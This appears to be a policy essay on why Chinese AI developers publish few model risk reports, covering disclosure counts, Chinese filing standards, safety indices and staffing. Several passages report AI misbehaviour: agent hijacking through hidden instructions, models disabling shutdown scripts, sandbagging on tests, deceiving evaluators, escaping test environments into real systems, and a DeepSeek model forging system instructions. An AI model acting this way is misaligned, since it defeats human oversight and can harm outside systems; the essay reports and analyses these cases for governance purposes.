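# Why Chinese AI developers publish so little about the risks of their models

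## What Chinese developers publish about risk and what is missing

Companies in the United States and China make most of the world's highly capable AI models. The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish risk reports for many of the models they release. In these reports, the developer describes which dangers it tested a specific model for, what it found and what it did in response. Chinese developers rarely publish such reports, although their best models trail the best American ones by only about six months. Competing explanations range from the design of Chinese regulation to the business a company could lose by admitting a danger. It matters which explanation is right because a company that tests its models but withholds the results calls for a different response from one that never ran the tests.

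### The companies and their models

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu are large technology groups with other businesses besides AI. Alibaba, an e-commerce company, develops the Qwen models, and Tencent develops Hunyuan. ByteDance owns TikTok, and Baidu built its business on a search engine. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai are start-ups. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models.

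AI brings in little money in China so far. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the combined earnings of the country's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The big groups can rely on income from their other businesses, but the start-ups have none. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai all run at a loss and have to keep releasing models to raise the funds they need to stay in business.

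Most of these companies also give away their best models as open-weight models, which means anyone can download and run the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the Chinese open-weight field, notes that even Baidu, which long preferred closed models, now releases the weights of some of its flagships. Many smaller, lesser-known laboratories also release open models; Interconnects, a newsletter on such models, ranked 19 Chinese contributors.

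Open weights change the purpose of a risk report. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once it releases the weights, it can do neither, and a user with some technical skill can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Outsiders who want to prepare for the model's dangers therefore need the report by the day of release.

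### System cards, safety frameworks and dangerous-capability tests

A system card is a document released with a model that reports its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card, which causes confusion because websites that host open-weight models use the same term for a model's description page, which may contain little more than benchmark scores and installation instructions. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Outsiders can use each model's system card to check whether the company has followed its framework.

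Both documents focus largely on dangerous-capability tests, which assess whether a model could give serious help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or could escape human control. A tester typically starts with a specific harm, such as an untrained person trying to grow a pathogen, and breaks it down into tasks. The model attempts the tasks, preferably in a version without its usual refusals, so that refusals don't lower its score. The tester then compares the score with a threshold set beforehand and with the performance of human experts, or of novices who have only a search engine. For cyber risks, the tester may give the model a simulated network to break into. Tests for loss of control check, for example, whether a model can copy itself to another machine or get round the software that monitors it. There is still no widely used standard for reporting the results.

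Behavioural safety tests measure how the finished product responds to users, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or how often a jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get past the refusals) succeeds. A good refusal score is worth having, but it offers limited reassurance about an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away while the underlying capability remains.

An assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) illustrates the detail a usable safety result contains. CAISI tested the model for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for its user. It gave the agent emails, calendar events and documents containing such instructions, covering four malicious tasks. It chose from 31 publicly known attacks, using one set of scenarios to select the most effective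 attack for each model, task and type of material. It then measured the percentage of new scenarios in which the model did what the attacker wanted. Z.ai itself had reported no results on agent-security benchmarks, so readers who wanted to know about hijacking had to rely on a foreign government's assessment.

Chinese companies' statements about safety are also hard to interpret because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". A company that describes work on the *anquan* of its model may mean that the model avoids forbidden political content, protects users' data, withstands hackers, or cannot help anyone build a weapon. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, renders the word as "safety/security", as in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated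 institute that tests AI models. In the half of the report that ChinAI had translated by then, the only results from the institute's own safety benchmark concerned hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, rather than weapons or loss of control. All fifteen models hallucinated at a rate above 10%.

CAICT's work is broader than that example suggests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* corrected the newsletter's earlier view that the benchmark had shrunk, citing detailed assessments of coding models found since then, though CAICT anonymised most of the results. Readers of a Chinese claim about *anquan* testing therefore need to know which risks the tester meant and which model the result belongs to, but the published text often specifies neither.

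### The SemiAnalysis count

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm based in California, published a review of what the nine companies introduced above disclose about the safety of their models. The review covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Of these, 741 were meant for products and 116 for research, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report with the fullest account of the method. The researchers recorded when each model first appeared in public, its licence and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results.

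SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it gave a figure or a substantive conclusion about a named model. The result could concern harmful or toxic output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General assurances such as DeepSeek's did not count. In a public document on its models and training, DeepSeek states that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests, develops internal systems for managing risk, and uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values. It also admits that it cannot rule out false output. These statements do not show how any particular version of a DeepSeek model performed on any test.

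The main figures in the breakdown below come from a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The number of results that came after launch comes from *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian computer-security site. The last row and the row on unstated timing are calculated by subtraction.

| Group of releases | Number | Share of all 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result tied to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
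| of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| of these, available only after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| of these, timing not stated | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| In neither main group | 13 | 1.5% |

The press accounts do not explain the remaining 13 releases. Judging by the counting rule, their documents probably said something about the model's safety but gave no result, which would exclude them from both the 31 and the group with no disclosure at all. The wording of the accounts does not settle this. Reuters describes the 813 as having "no safety disclosure", which fits this explanation, but Antipov describes them as releases without public test results. Under that description, releases that mentioned safety without giving a result would be counted among the 813, and the 13 would remain unexplained. Even if all 13 were full disclosures, the share would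 rise only from 3.6% to 5.1%.

The timing of publication matters more. When results came out after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. In six weeks, copies of an open-weight model can spread too widely to be recalled. After 349 days, a successor has usually replaced the model, and the report is of little use to most readers.

Few of the published results covered the gravest risks. Of the nine documents available by launch, only four dealt with behavioural safety and only three included tests of cyber or biological capability. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model, meaning one close to the most capable available, with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, came closest.

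Antipov singles out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as the most noticeable gap, since 93% of them lack published results. That is slightly below the share for all 857 releases, so it gives no sign that companies are more secretive about reasoning models than about the rest. The gap is worrying because these models are advancing fastest.

### What the 3.6% measures

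The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. The nine companies had 857 releases, about 95 each, which is far more than the number of flagship models any of them has launched. The total includes different sizes and variants of the same model, and SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship's result toward its smaller or modified versions. If a company releases a model in six sizes, each in a raw version and a version tuned for conversation, that makes twelve releases. If it then publishes a thorough safety report on only the largest conversational version, it scores one out of twelve, about 8%, even though it has reported on the model that matters most.

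The strict rule makes sense because a smaller or retrained variant can behave quite differently from the flagship, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. But 3.6% is therefore not the share of leading Chinese models with a safety report, which could be considerably higher. The published accounts of the review do not give that share.

A single toxicity score was enough for SemiAnalysis to include a release in the 31. The developer did not have to test for biological or cyber risks, explain its method, or describe what it did about the findings. If SemiAnalysis had counted only documents comparable to a full system card, the number would almost certainly have been smaller. Accepting such limited results makes the disclosures look better than they are, although counting every variant makes the companies look worse than their record on flagship models.

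The early part of the sample also includes releases from before system cards were common, since few developers anywhere published them for language models in 2021. The press accounts do not break the results down by year, so readers cannot tell whether reporting has risen as the practice spread.

SemiAnalysis did not calculate a comparable figure for American companies. Reuters reports only that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or cards for some major launches. Comparing 3.6% with an assumed 100% for American companies would be a mistake, because they also release small and specialised variants. Under the same rules, a detailed card for one flagship would leave those variants without a result. The difference between the two countries is probably large, because many leading American models come with long reports, but this review does not measure it.

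SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies on safety by their individual percentages, since firms name and number their versions differently. A company that gives each model size its own name will look worse than one that treats the whole family as a single release. SemiAnalysis also stressed that the lack of a published result does not prove that no test was run. Baptista, who reported the review for Reuters, likewise described it as a measure of public disclosure, not of whether companies test internally. The 3.6% figure does mean that someone who picks a Chinese release at random and looks for a published safety result will almost always find none.

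The finding about frontier text models is stronger because it does not depend on how many variants a company releases. One flagship with public tests in all three areas would have overturned it. The standard is demanding, since a model with good cyber and biological tests would still fail it without tests on loss of control. But together with the fact that only three documents cover cyber or biological capability, the finding shows that the gap concerns the most serious risks and is not just an effect of how model variants are counted.

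### The grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades eight companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked a panel of independent experts to assign the grades in December 2025. Five of the companies are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) and three are Chinese (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud).

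All three Chinese companies scored in the D range, with Alibaba Cloud last at D-minus, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud failed on safety frameworks. None of the three had a public framework, though Z.ai had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk. The lack of frameworks compounds the lack of system cards, because without a framework, outsiders cannot tell which results a company considers alarming or how it would respond, and any test scores it published would be harder to interpret.

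Even the top companies scored no higher than the C range. Anthropic came first, narrowly ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the best performers still lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term strategies for managing risk. American companies publish much more about their models, but they have not persuaded this panel that they could control a far more capable one.

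The reviewers did praise China's requirements that companies label AI-generated content and report incidents, as well as its voluntary national standards for managing AI risk in a structured way. They thought these rules gave Chinese firms a firmer baseline of accountability on some indicators than their Western counterparts had. Companies that tell the public almost nothing about dangerous capabilities therefore still had binding duties of other kinds.

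The index has limits as evidence on public reporting. Its overall grades combine disclosure with strategy, governance and harm to current users, so a D does not measure how much a company publishes. The grades are also not fully independent of the SemiAnalysis findings, since a panel can hardly give credit for a test or policy that no one outside the company knows about. The two agree largely because both reflect the same lack of published information. The index also stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025, before the most interesting Chinese releases of 2026.

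### Z.ai's change of course in 2026

Z.ai moved first, warning on 14 August 2026 that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). This was an unusual admission for a Chinese developer to make about a model it was about to give away. Delay is one of the few safeguards available to a company that releases open weights, because later fixes will not reach the copies already in circulation.

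*The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) counted the staged release and Z.ai's billion-dollar commitment to interpretability among the most significant frontier safety steps by a Chinese developer to date. Interpretability is research into what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer. The two steps came within little more than a month of each other. Neither is a substitute for a risk report. Outsiders can infer from the two-week delay that the company saw a danger, but not how large it was or how much the extra work reduced it. The warning also advertises the model's abilities. Still, the staged release is a real change from GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai had reported no agent-security results.

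Low reporting across nine companies as different as ByteDance and DeepSeek suggests shared causes, and national regulation is an obvious candidate. But a shared cause alone cannot explain why Z.ai went further than the others, or why it did so in the summer of 2026 and not a year earlier. General secrecy does not explain the pattern well either, because some companies have published scores for harmful output or refusals, while almost none have published tests of biological or cyber capability, the results outsiders would most need before someone else downloads the weights.

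## Rules that target content and reports that go only to regulators

A Chinese company that launches a chatbot has to account for its safety to the government, but not to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI, is chiefly concerned with content security, which means keeping illegal, politically forbidden or socially harmful material out of what a service produces. This suggests that companies run the tests the regulator asks for and show it the results, but publish no reports on biological weapons or loss of control simply because nobody with power over them has asked for any.

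The explanation rests on two claims, that the regulator asks mainly about content and that companies' answers stay private. These need separate checks because either could be true without the other. A company could publish its content tests, or it could report privately to the regulator on weapons risks.

### How a chatbot gets through filing

The CAC's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, call them China's first comprehensive regulation of public-facing generative AI. Under Article 17, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register its model with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launch, a process known as filing. A general-purpose chatbot clearly falls under this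 rule because it can discuss politics with millions of people. Under Article 4, the company must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial matters, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

The detailed tests for those broad aims are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, oversees it, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it. The standard is formally a recommendation, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing, and Zhang and colleagues treat its tests as steps a provider must pass before offering a model to the public.

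The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, pornography, and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The remaining two, grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones, matter mainly for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

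A company preparing a chatbot samples each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. After collecting the data, it repeats the check and then filters all the data. Assessors inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data (text, images, audio or video) by hand, and at least 96% must pass. They also run keyword searches or classifiers over at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

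The next test concerns the model's answers. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks, and updates it at least once a month. People judge the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and software judges its answers to a random sample of at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

To test refusals, the company needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. Testers draw at least 300 from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

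These pass marks would make little sense in a dangerous-capability test. A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but a single complete and correct recipe for a pathogen could do more harm than all the other answers combined. The testers also leave the model's trained refusals in place, so a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but declines to would do well.

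A chatbot that gave bomb-making instructions could fail the assessment for promoting terrorism or endangering national security. But the assessment is about what the answers contain, and none of its 31 risk categories mentions biological or chemical weapons, cyber attacks or escape from human control. In an earlier text, from February 2024, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons, as Zhang and colleagues point out. It did not include these in the list of risks that companies now test for.

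A company can meet every transparency requirement in the standard without publishing any test results, which stay with the company and its assessors. On most items, the assessor reviews the company's records and test results and finds it either compliant or non-compliant. The company must tell the public whom the service suits and for what uses, its limitations, a summary of the models and algorithms behind it, and what personal information it collects. It does not have to disclose pass rates. After an important update, the company must assess the model again, but it does so in-house and keeps the record.

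### The filing compared with a system card

Filings and system cards overlap mainly on harmful answers and refusals. The filing leaves out dangerous capabilities, but Zhang and colleagues found that recent Anthropic and OpenAI cards assess them with knowledge questions, agent tasks and uplift studies (trials of how much a model helps people with a harmful task).

| Item | Filing under the 2025 standard | Typical system card for a leading American model |
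|---|---|---|
| Subject | A service offered to the public | A named model |
| Training data | Samples must reach 96% (by hand) and 98% (by software) | No common pass mark |
| Harmful answers | At least 90% of sampled answers free of 31 listed risks | Results on tests the developer chose |
| Refusals | At least 95% where the model should refuse, at most 5% where it should answer | Refusal and jailbreak results, no common pass mark |
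| Biological, chemical and cyber capability | No separate test | Knowledge tests, agent tasks, uplift studies |
| Loss of control | No separate test | Tests the developer chose |
| Readers | The regulator and assessors | Anyone |

China's system is stricter than America's on content. Every company must meet the same pass marks and get approval before launch, whereas an American developer can choose its own tests and decide what counts as a good result. But officials may not apply the standard strictly. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard for foreign readers, doubted that the tougher measures could be enforced in an industry where companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

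The filing is a poor substitute for a risk report on an open-weight model. The standard applies to companies that offer a service through a chat window, a programming interface or something similar, and its definition does not mention downloadable model weights. Zhang and colleagues also cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that describes exemptions for open-source models as a prominent part of Chinese regulation. A company's filing on its chatbot may therefore be complete without covering what the same model can do after someone removes its refusals.

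### Incidents and software vulnerabilities

China's 2025 National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures require companies to report serious incidents to the state but not to the public, according to Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who writes the newsletter AI Under Heaven. American federal law does not guarantee public disclosure either.

When an AI agent causes damage at another company, the public can sometimes learn about it from the victim. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI published its own account. Colville argues that disclosure by the developer or the victim would be less reliable under the Chinese rules.

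TC260 added guidelines on emergencies at generative AI services in September 2025. Companies are to sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and TC260 recommends that they monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. The categories cover AI-generated cyber attacks and tampering with models, so the guidelines are closer to what a system card addresses than the 31 content risks are. But an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, so a company whose model could help someone build a weapon has no incident to report until someone tries.

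China also regulates how researchers and companies disclose software vulnerabilities, the flaws in code that attackers exploit. AI models can now find such flaws, and the flaws a model finds are evidence of what it can do, so these rules also affect what the public can learn about the models.

Z.ai published such a list for GLM-5.3, the model it had delayed because of its hacking ability. The company claimed that the list contained only vulnerabilities already public. It later removed the list and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville thinks the change shows that companies can disclose such findings only as far as the government lets them.

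That may be right, but it is unclear from Z.ai's statement whether an official asked for the change or the company acted out of caution. Vulnerabilities are usually kept secret to give someone time to fix them, which is no reason to hide flaws that everyone can already look up. If Z.ai described its list correctly, taking it down did nothing to hinder attackers. The removal did make the model harder for outsiders to judge, and the state databases will not fill that gap unless they record that GLM-5.3 found a particular flaw. This is the clearest case so far in which Chinese disclosure rules appear to have reduced public information about a model's dangerous abilities, although it rests on a single account and concerns only cyber risk.

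### What the AI Safety Governance Framework adds

Chinese officials do worry about catastrophic risks. Their fullest statement on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has updated every year since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Despite its name, it is government guidance for the whole field, not a company's safety framework.

Version 2.0 of the framework came out in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it treats catastrophic risk in much more depth than the previous version. TC260 warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Models trained on very broad collections of text may absorb the basics of such weapons, and terrorists could use the models to learn more. People's Daily's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* quotes TC260's warning that extremists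 might then design, manufacture and use the weapons. One proposed remedy was to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data.

On loss of control, TC260 wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages and to have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It also acknowledged that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but in response it proposed little more than better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

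TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more concrete. It lists ways a model may depart from its developers' expectations: acquiring system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypassing safeguards, deceiving evaluators, hiding its true abilities or refusing instructions. In a separate box, it cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of others that deliberately underperformed when they detected a test. It also describes models breaking out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores.

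TC260 gives misuse similar attention. It expects AI to let attackers carry out complex cyber attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. It is also concerned that an agent with a legitimate task might start an attack by itself. The preface raises the possibility of AI improving itself faster than people can foresee or control.

TC260 treats secrecy about safeguards as a weakness. It notes that the makers of closed models design their safety mechanisms alone, by opaque rules, and that outsiders find these mechanisms hard to audit. It also worries that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that no one can repair every copy.

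None of this is binding on companies. *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a programme from the Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News, described version 3.0 as guidance, not compulsory law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the programme that he agreed, but added that regulators could use version 3.0 as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson likewise said that it set out recommendations, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026).

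Like the Framework, the 2025 content standard is formally a recommendation. But companies have to take the content standard seriously because it is tied to filing, and without filing they cannot legally launch a public chatbot covered by the Interim Measures. No such approval depends on the Framework, so a company can ignore what TC260 writes there about deceptive models and still launch its chatbot on time.

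Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn the guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does with comparable documents. They cited rules on labelling AI-generated content, which followed the first version of the guidance within about a year. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, says the Framework is intended to shape national standards, then rules for each industry, and finally the way companies grade their own risks.

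Early signs suggest, however, that TC260 will focus on other subjects. The committee set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, and its chair called for anticipating frontier risks. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI, the committee's priorities for the year included agents, humanlike chatbots, safety guardrails and personal data. Work on agent safety may well come to cover some loss-of-control risks. The newsletter's list did not include biological and chemical weapons or the publication of test results.

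### Proposals for new duties

A national AI law could impose duties that the Framework does not. China has no such law yet, but two groups of legal scholars have been drafting proposals, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other around the China University of Political Science and Law. Both took up extreme risks in spring 2026. The Academy's group outlined a fourth version of its model law, which would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophic crises, including those caused by a loss of control. The other group called for safety standards for frontier models, warning mechanisms, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks.

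These proposals would go well beyond the 31 content risks. But *AI Safety in China* reports only duties to assess, monitor, warn and respond, and a company could carry out all of them without telling the public what it found. The Academy had published only an outline at that stage, and it is uncertain whether the state will adopt either group's ideas.

Zhang and colleagues propose a quicker route through China's existing emergency response system. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Chinese emergency law divides the handling of such events into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that company safety frameworks would suit the first two. Developers would plan precautions, and regular tests would provide early warning, as seismic monitoring does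 for earthquakes.

They would build this into filing by adding two requirements:

- Alongside its records on training data and monitoring, a company would maintain a safety framework with several thresholds beyond its current model's abilities, and the extra safeguards it would introduce at each one.
- The security assessment would include tests for catastrophic risks. Companies might, for example, have to run a set of tests from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory on every new frontier model and report the results.

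The idea is practical because companies already know how to file, and officials already refuse approval when a model fails a numerical test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge some of its weaknesses. Poor tests or badly chosen thresholds would give false reassurance, and companies that audit themselves may report too little. A more important problem for public reporting is that a company could satisfy both requirements by sending its framework and results only to the regulator. Officials would then learn far more about dangerous capabilities, but people downloading the weights might learn nothing.

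### Why private reporting might discourage public reports

Nobody has identified a Chinese rule that forbids companies to publish the results of safety tests. Some companies publish awkward findings. Colville recounts that DeepSeek's technical papers describe a model that reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. A company that can admit this could presumably publish a refusal rate. The vulnerability rules may restrict one kind of cyber finding, but they do not explain the missing results on biology or loss of control.

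American companies began publishing safety frameworks before the law required them to. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, two years before California passed a law requiring large developers to have one. Something other than a legal duty must therefore have made publication worthwhile in the United States, or unattractive in China.

Defenders of the regulatory explanation can reply that private reporting gives companies less reason to publish. A Chinese developer most needs to satisfy the officials who can block a launch, and they already have its filing. A second report for the public would take staff time without speeding up approval. It could also cause trouble, since journalists or rivals might compare the published figures with those in the filing or demand to know why a model that satisfied the regulator had failed 8% of its content tests. American developers make no equivalent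 filing with a federal regulator, so a public report is one of the few ways they can reassure customers and officials at the same time. Even CAICT anonymises most of its results, which suggests that Chinese institutions see little need to name companies that score badly.

This reply is persuasive for content tests. A company that has completed a filing already knows its pass rates and refusal rates, and could publish them with little extra work, but SemiAnalysis found hardly any published results. Many of the releases it counted may not have needed their own filing, but published results are so rare that companies must be withholding many that exist, as they would if they habitually reported only to the regulator.

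The regulatory explanation is much less persuasive for dangerous capabilities. Filing does not cover them, so a public report on a model's biological or cyber abilities would not repeat anything the regulator already has. For many companies, it would be the first such report written for anyone. The rules can still help explain why these reports are missing, because a company under pressure to release its next model will assign its testers to the questions that decide approval. But that explains why companies might not run the tests at all, and it depends on how much they would spend on safety if no official required it. Adding dangerous-capability tests to filing, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would partly settle whether regulation is the main cause. If it is, companies would soon run many more of these tests but still publish very few of the results.

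## Small safety teams and limited concern about catastrophic risk

Since filing does not require dangerous-capability tests, a Chinese developer runs them only if its managers choose to spend staff time and computing power on them. Perhaps most managers have chosen not to, leaving their companies with no results to report.

Developers might neglect this work because they have too few specialists, lack money and chips, or doubt that the danger is real or near. More chips would help a company that wants to run the tests but can't afford to, while a company whose leaders consider catastrophe unrealistic would use them to train a bigger model.

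In May 2026, Inferential Gap, a newsletter on China and AI, made the case that Chinese developers invest little in safety. Its author checked the latest blogs, technical reports or model cards from eight leading Chinese developers (the notes list seven, including Tencent and ByteDance) and found no safety results. This alone does not show that the companies invest little, because a company that tests in secret would also publish no results. The author also cites outside tests in which DeepSeek and Moonshot models gave riskier answers than leading American models to questions with both harmless and harmful uses. These tests are better evidence, since weak safeguards suggest that a company did little safety work, although it could also have found the weakness and released the model anyway.

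### Young staff and few visible safety jobs

The best public data on hiring come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, collected the jobs that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba were advertising in June 2026. The Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 years at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

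Part of the gap comes from postings that stated no requirement, which Wu and colleagues counted as requiring zero years. Among postings that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years and the American average was still 5.5. The Chinese government also urges universities to place graduates through campus recruitment, and campus postings made up nearly 20% of the open engineering jobs at the Chinese companies. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company hires for ability, not experience.

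In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, reports that students made up a large share of the core contributors at the laboratories he visited. Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), by someone who travelled with him, describes interns in their mid-twenties, most of them doctoral students, who stay for a year or two and have the same access to data and computing power as full employees.

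Young computer scientists can run a ready-made benchmark of harmful prompts, but they would find it much harder to design a test of whether a model helps a novice grow a virus. That takes a biologist who knows where novices usually fail. Someone also has to decide what score should stop a release and tell the chief executive when a launch must wait, which would be hard for an intern. Companies that recruit mainly from computer science departments probably have few people suited to either task.

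But the Epoch figures cover technical staff in general. Wu and colleagues did not count safety jobs, and nobody appears to have published a headcount of safety staff at the leading Chinese companies. The public evidence is patchy. In June 2026 DeepSeek was hiring for 33 positions in seven categories, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*. None of the categories was named after safety, though "deep learning research" could include safety researchers. Most of the vacancies were for engineers who build software for AI agents, The Strategist reported.

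Size constrains the start-ups too. Moonshot has just over 300 employees, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI hiring boom belies a struggling job market* (2026). A safety team of ten would be about 3% of its entire workforce, including sales and office staff.

### ByteDance's safety department

In October 2026, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced a separate department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Its head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, the department will write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests and safeguards, and monitor risks, including the risk that models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Seed moved its existing Responsible AI team and part of its chatbot team into the new department.

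Chinese press reports called the department the first of its kind at a leading Chinese AI laboratory. Lianhe Zaobao noted that most Chinese model developers had until then handled safety and alignment (making a model act as people intend) as part of company-wide security and compliance. That arrangement suits the filing system, in which compliance staff have to get a product past the regulator.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Z.ai signed a Chinese industry pledge on AI safety in December 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the signatories promised, among other things, to build organisational structures for the security of their most advanced systems. If ByteDance really was the first to set up a separate department, these four rivals had still not done so nearly two years after signing, although a company could keep the promise in other ways.

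ByteDance plans to hire ten researchers at first, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, to join the staff it has already transferred to the team. Ten is a small number for ByteDance, which had nearly 100 openings for Seed in the United States alone in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance hiring for AI team in US*.

Computing power may matter more than the headcount. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reported that the new team would get resources comparable to those of the teams building frontier models. The company's statement, quoted in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, more vaguely promises resources and support in keeping with frontier-model research. Seed also intends to seek independent testing, but the press accounts mention no promise to publish the results.

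The announcement supports the idea that Chinese developers had underinvested in this work. Seed explained the change in its recruitment post, saying that safety would partly determine whether companies could deploy models on a large scale. Customers will hesitate to give an agent their passwords if it might act without their permission, so ByteDance now has a business reason to employ people who can prevent this behaviour.

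### Money and computing power

Testing for dangerous capabilities uses chips that could be training the next model. Testers may have to run an agent through a long task many times, then do the same with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Safeguards also use computing power. Inferential Gap cites OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, which applies the company's safety policies while a model is in use and has accounted for up to 16% of the computing power associated with some launches. That figure covers safeguards and not testing, but a company with few chips that does both will have noticeably less computing power for other work.

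Chinese companies have a small supply of chips. Leaders at Alibaba and DeepSeek have named this shortage as a main reason their models trail American ones, and every laboratory Lambert visited wanted more Nvidia chips. Inferential Gap points out that export controls on chips make safety work more expensive for Chinese companies, which is awkward for Americans who support the controls while criticising those companies for weak safety work.

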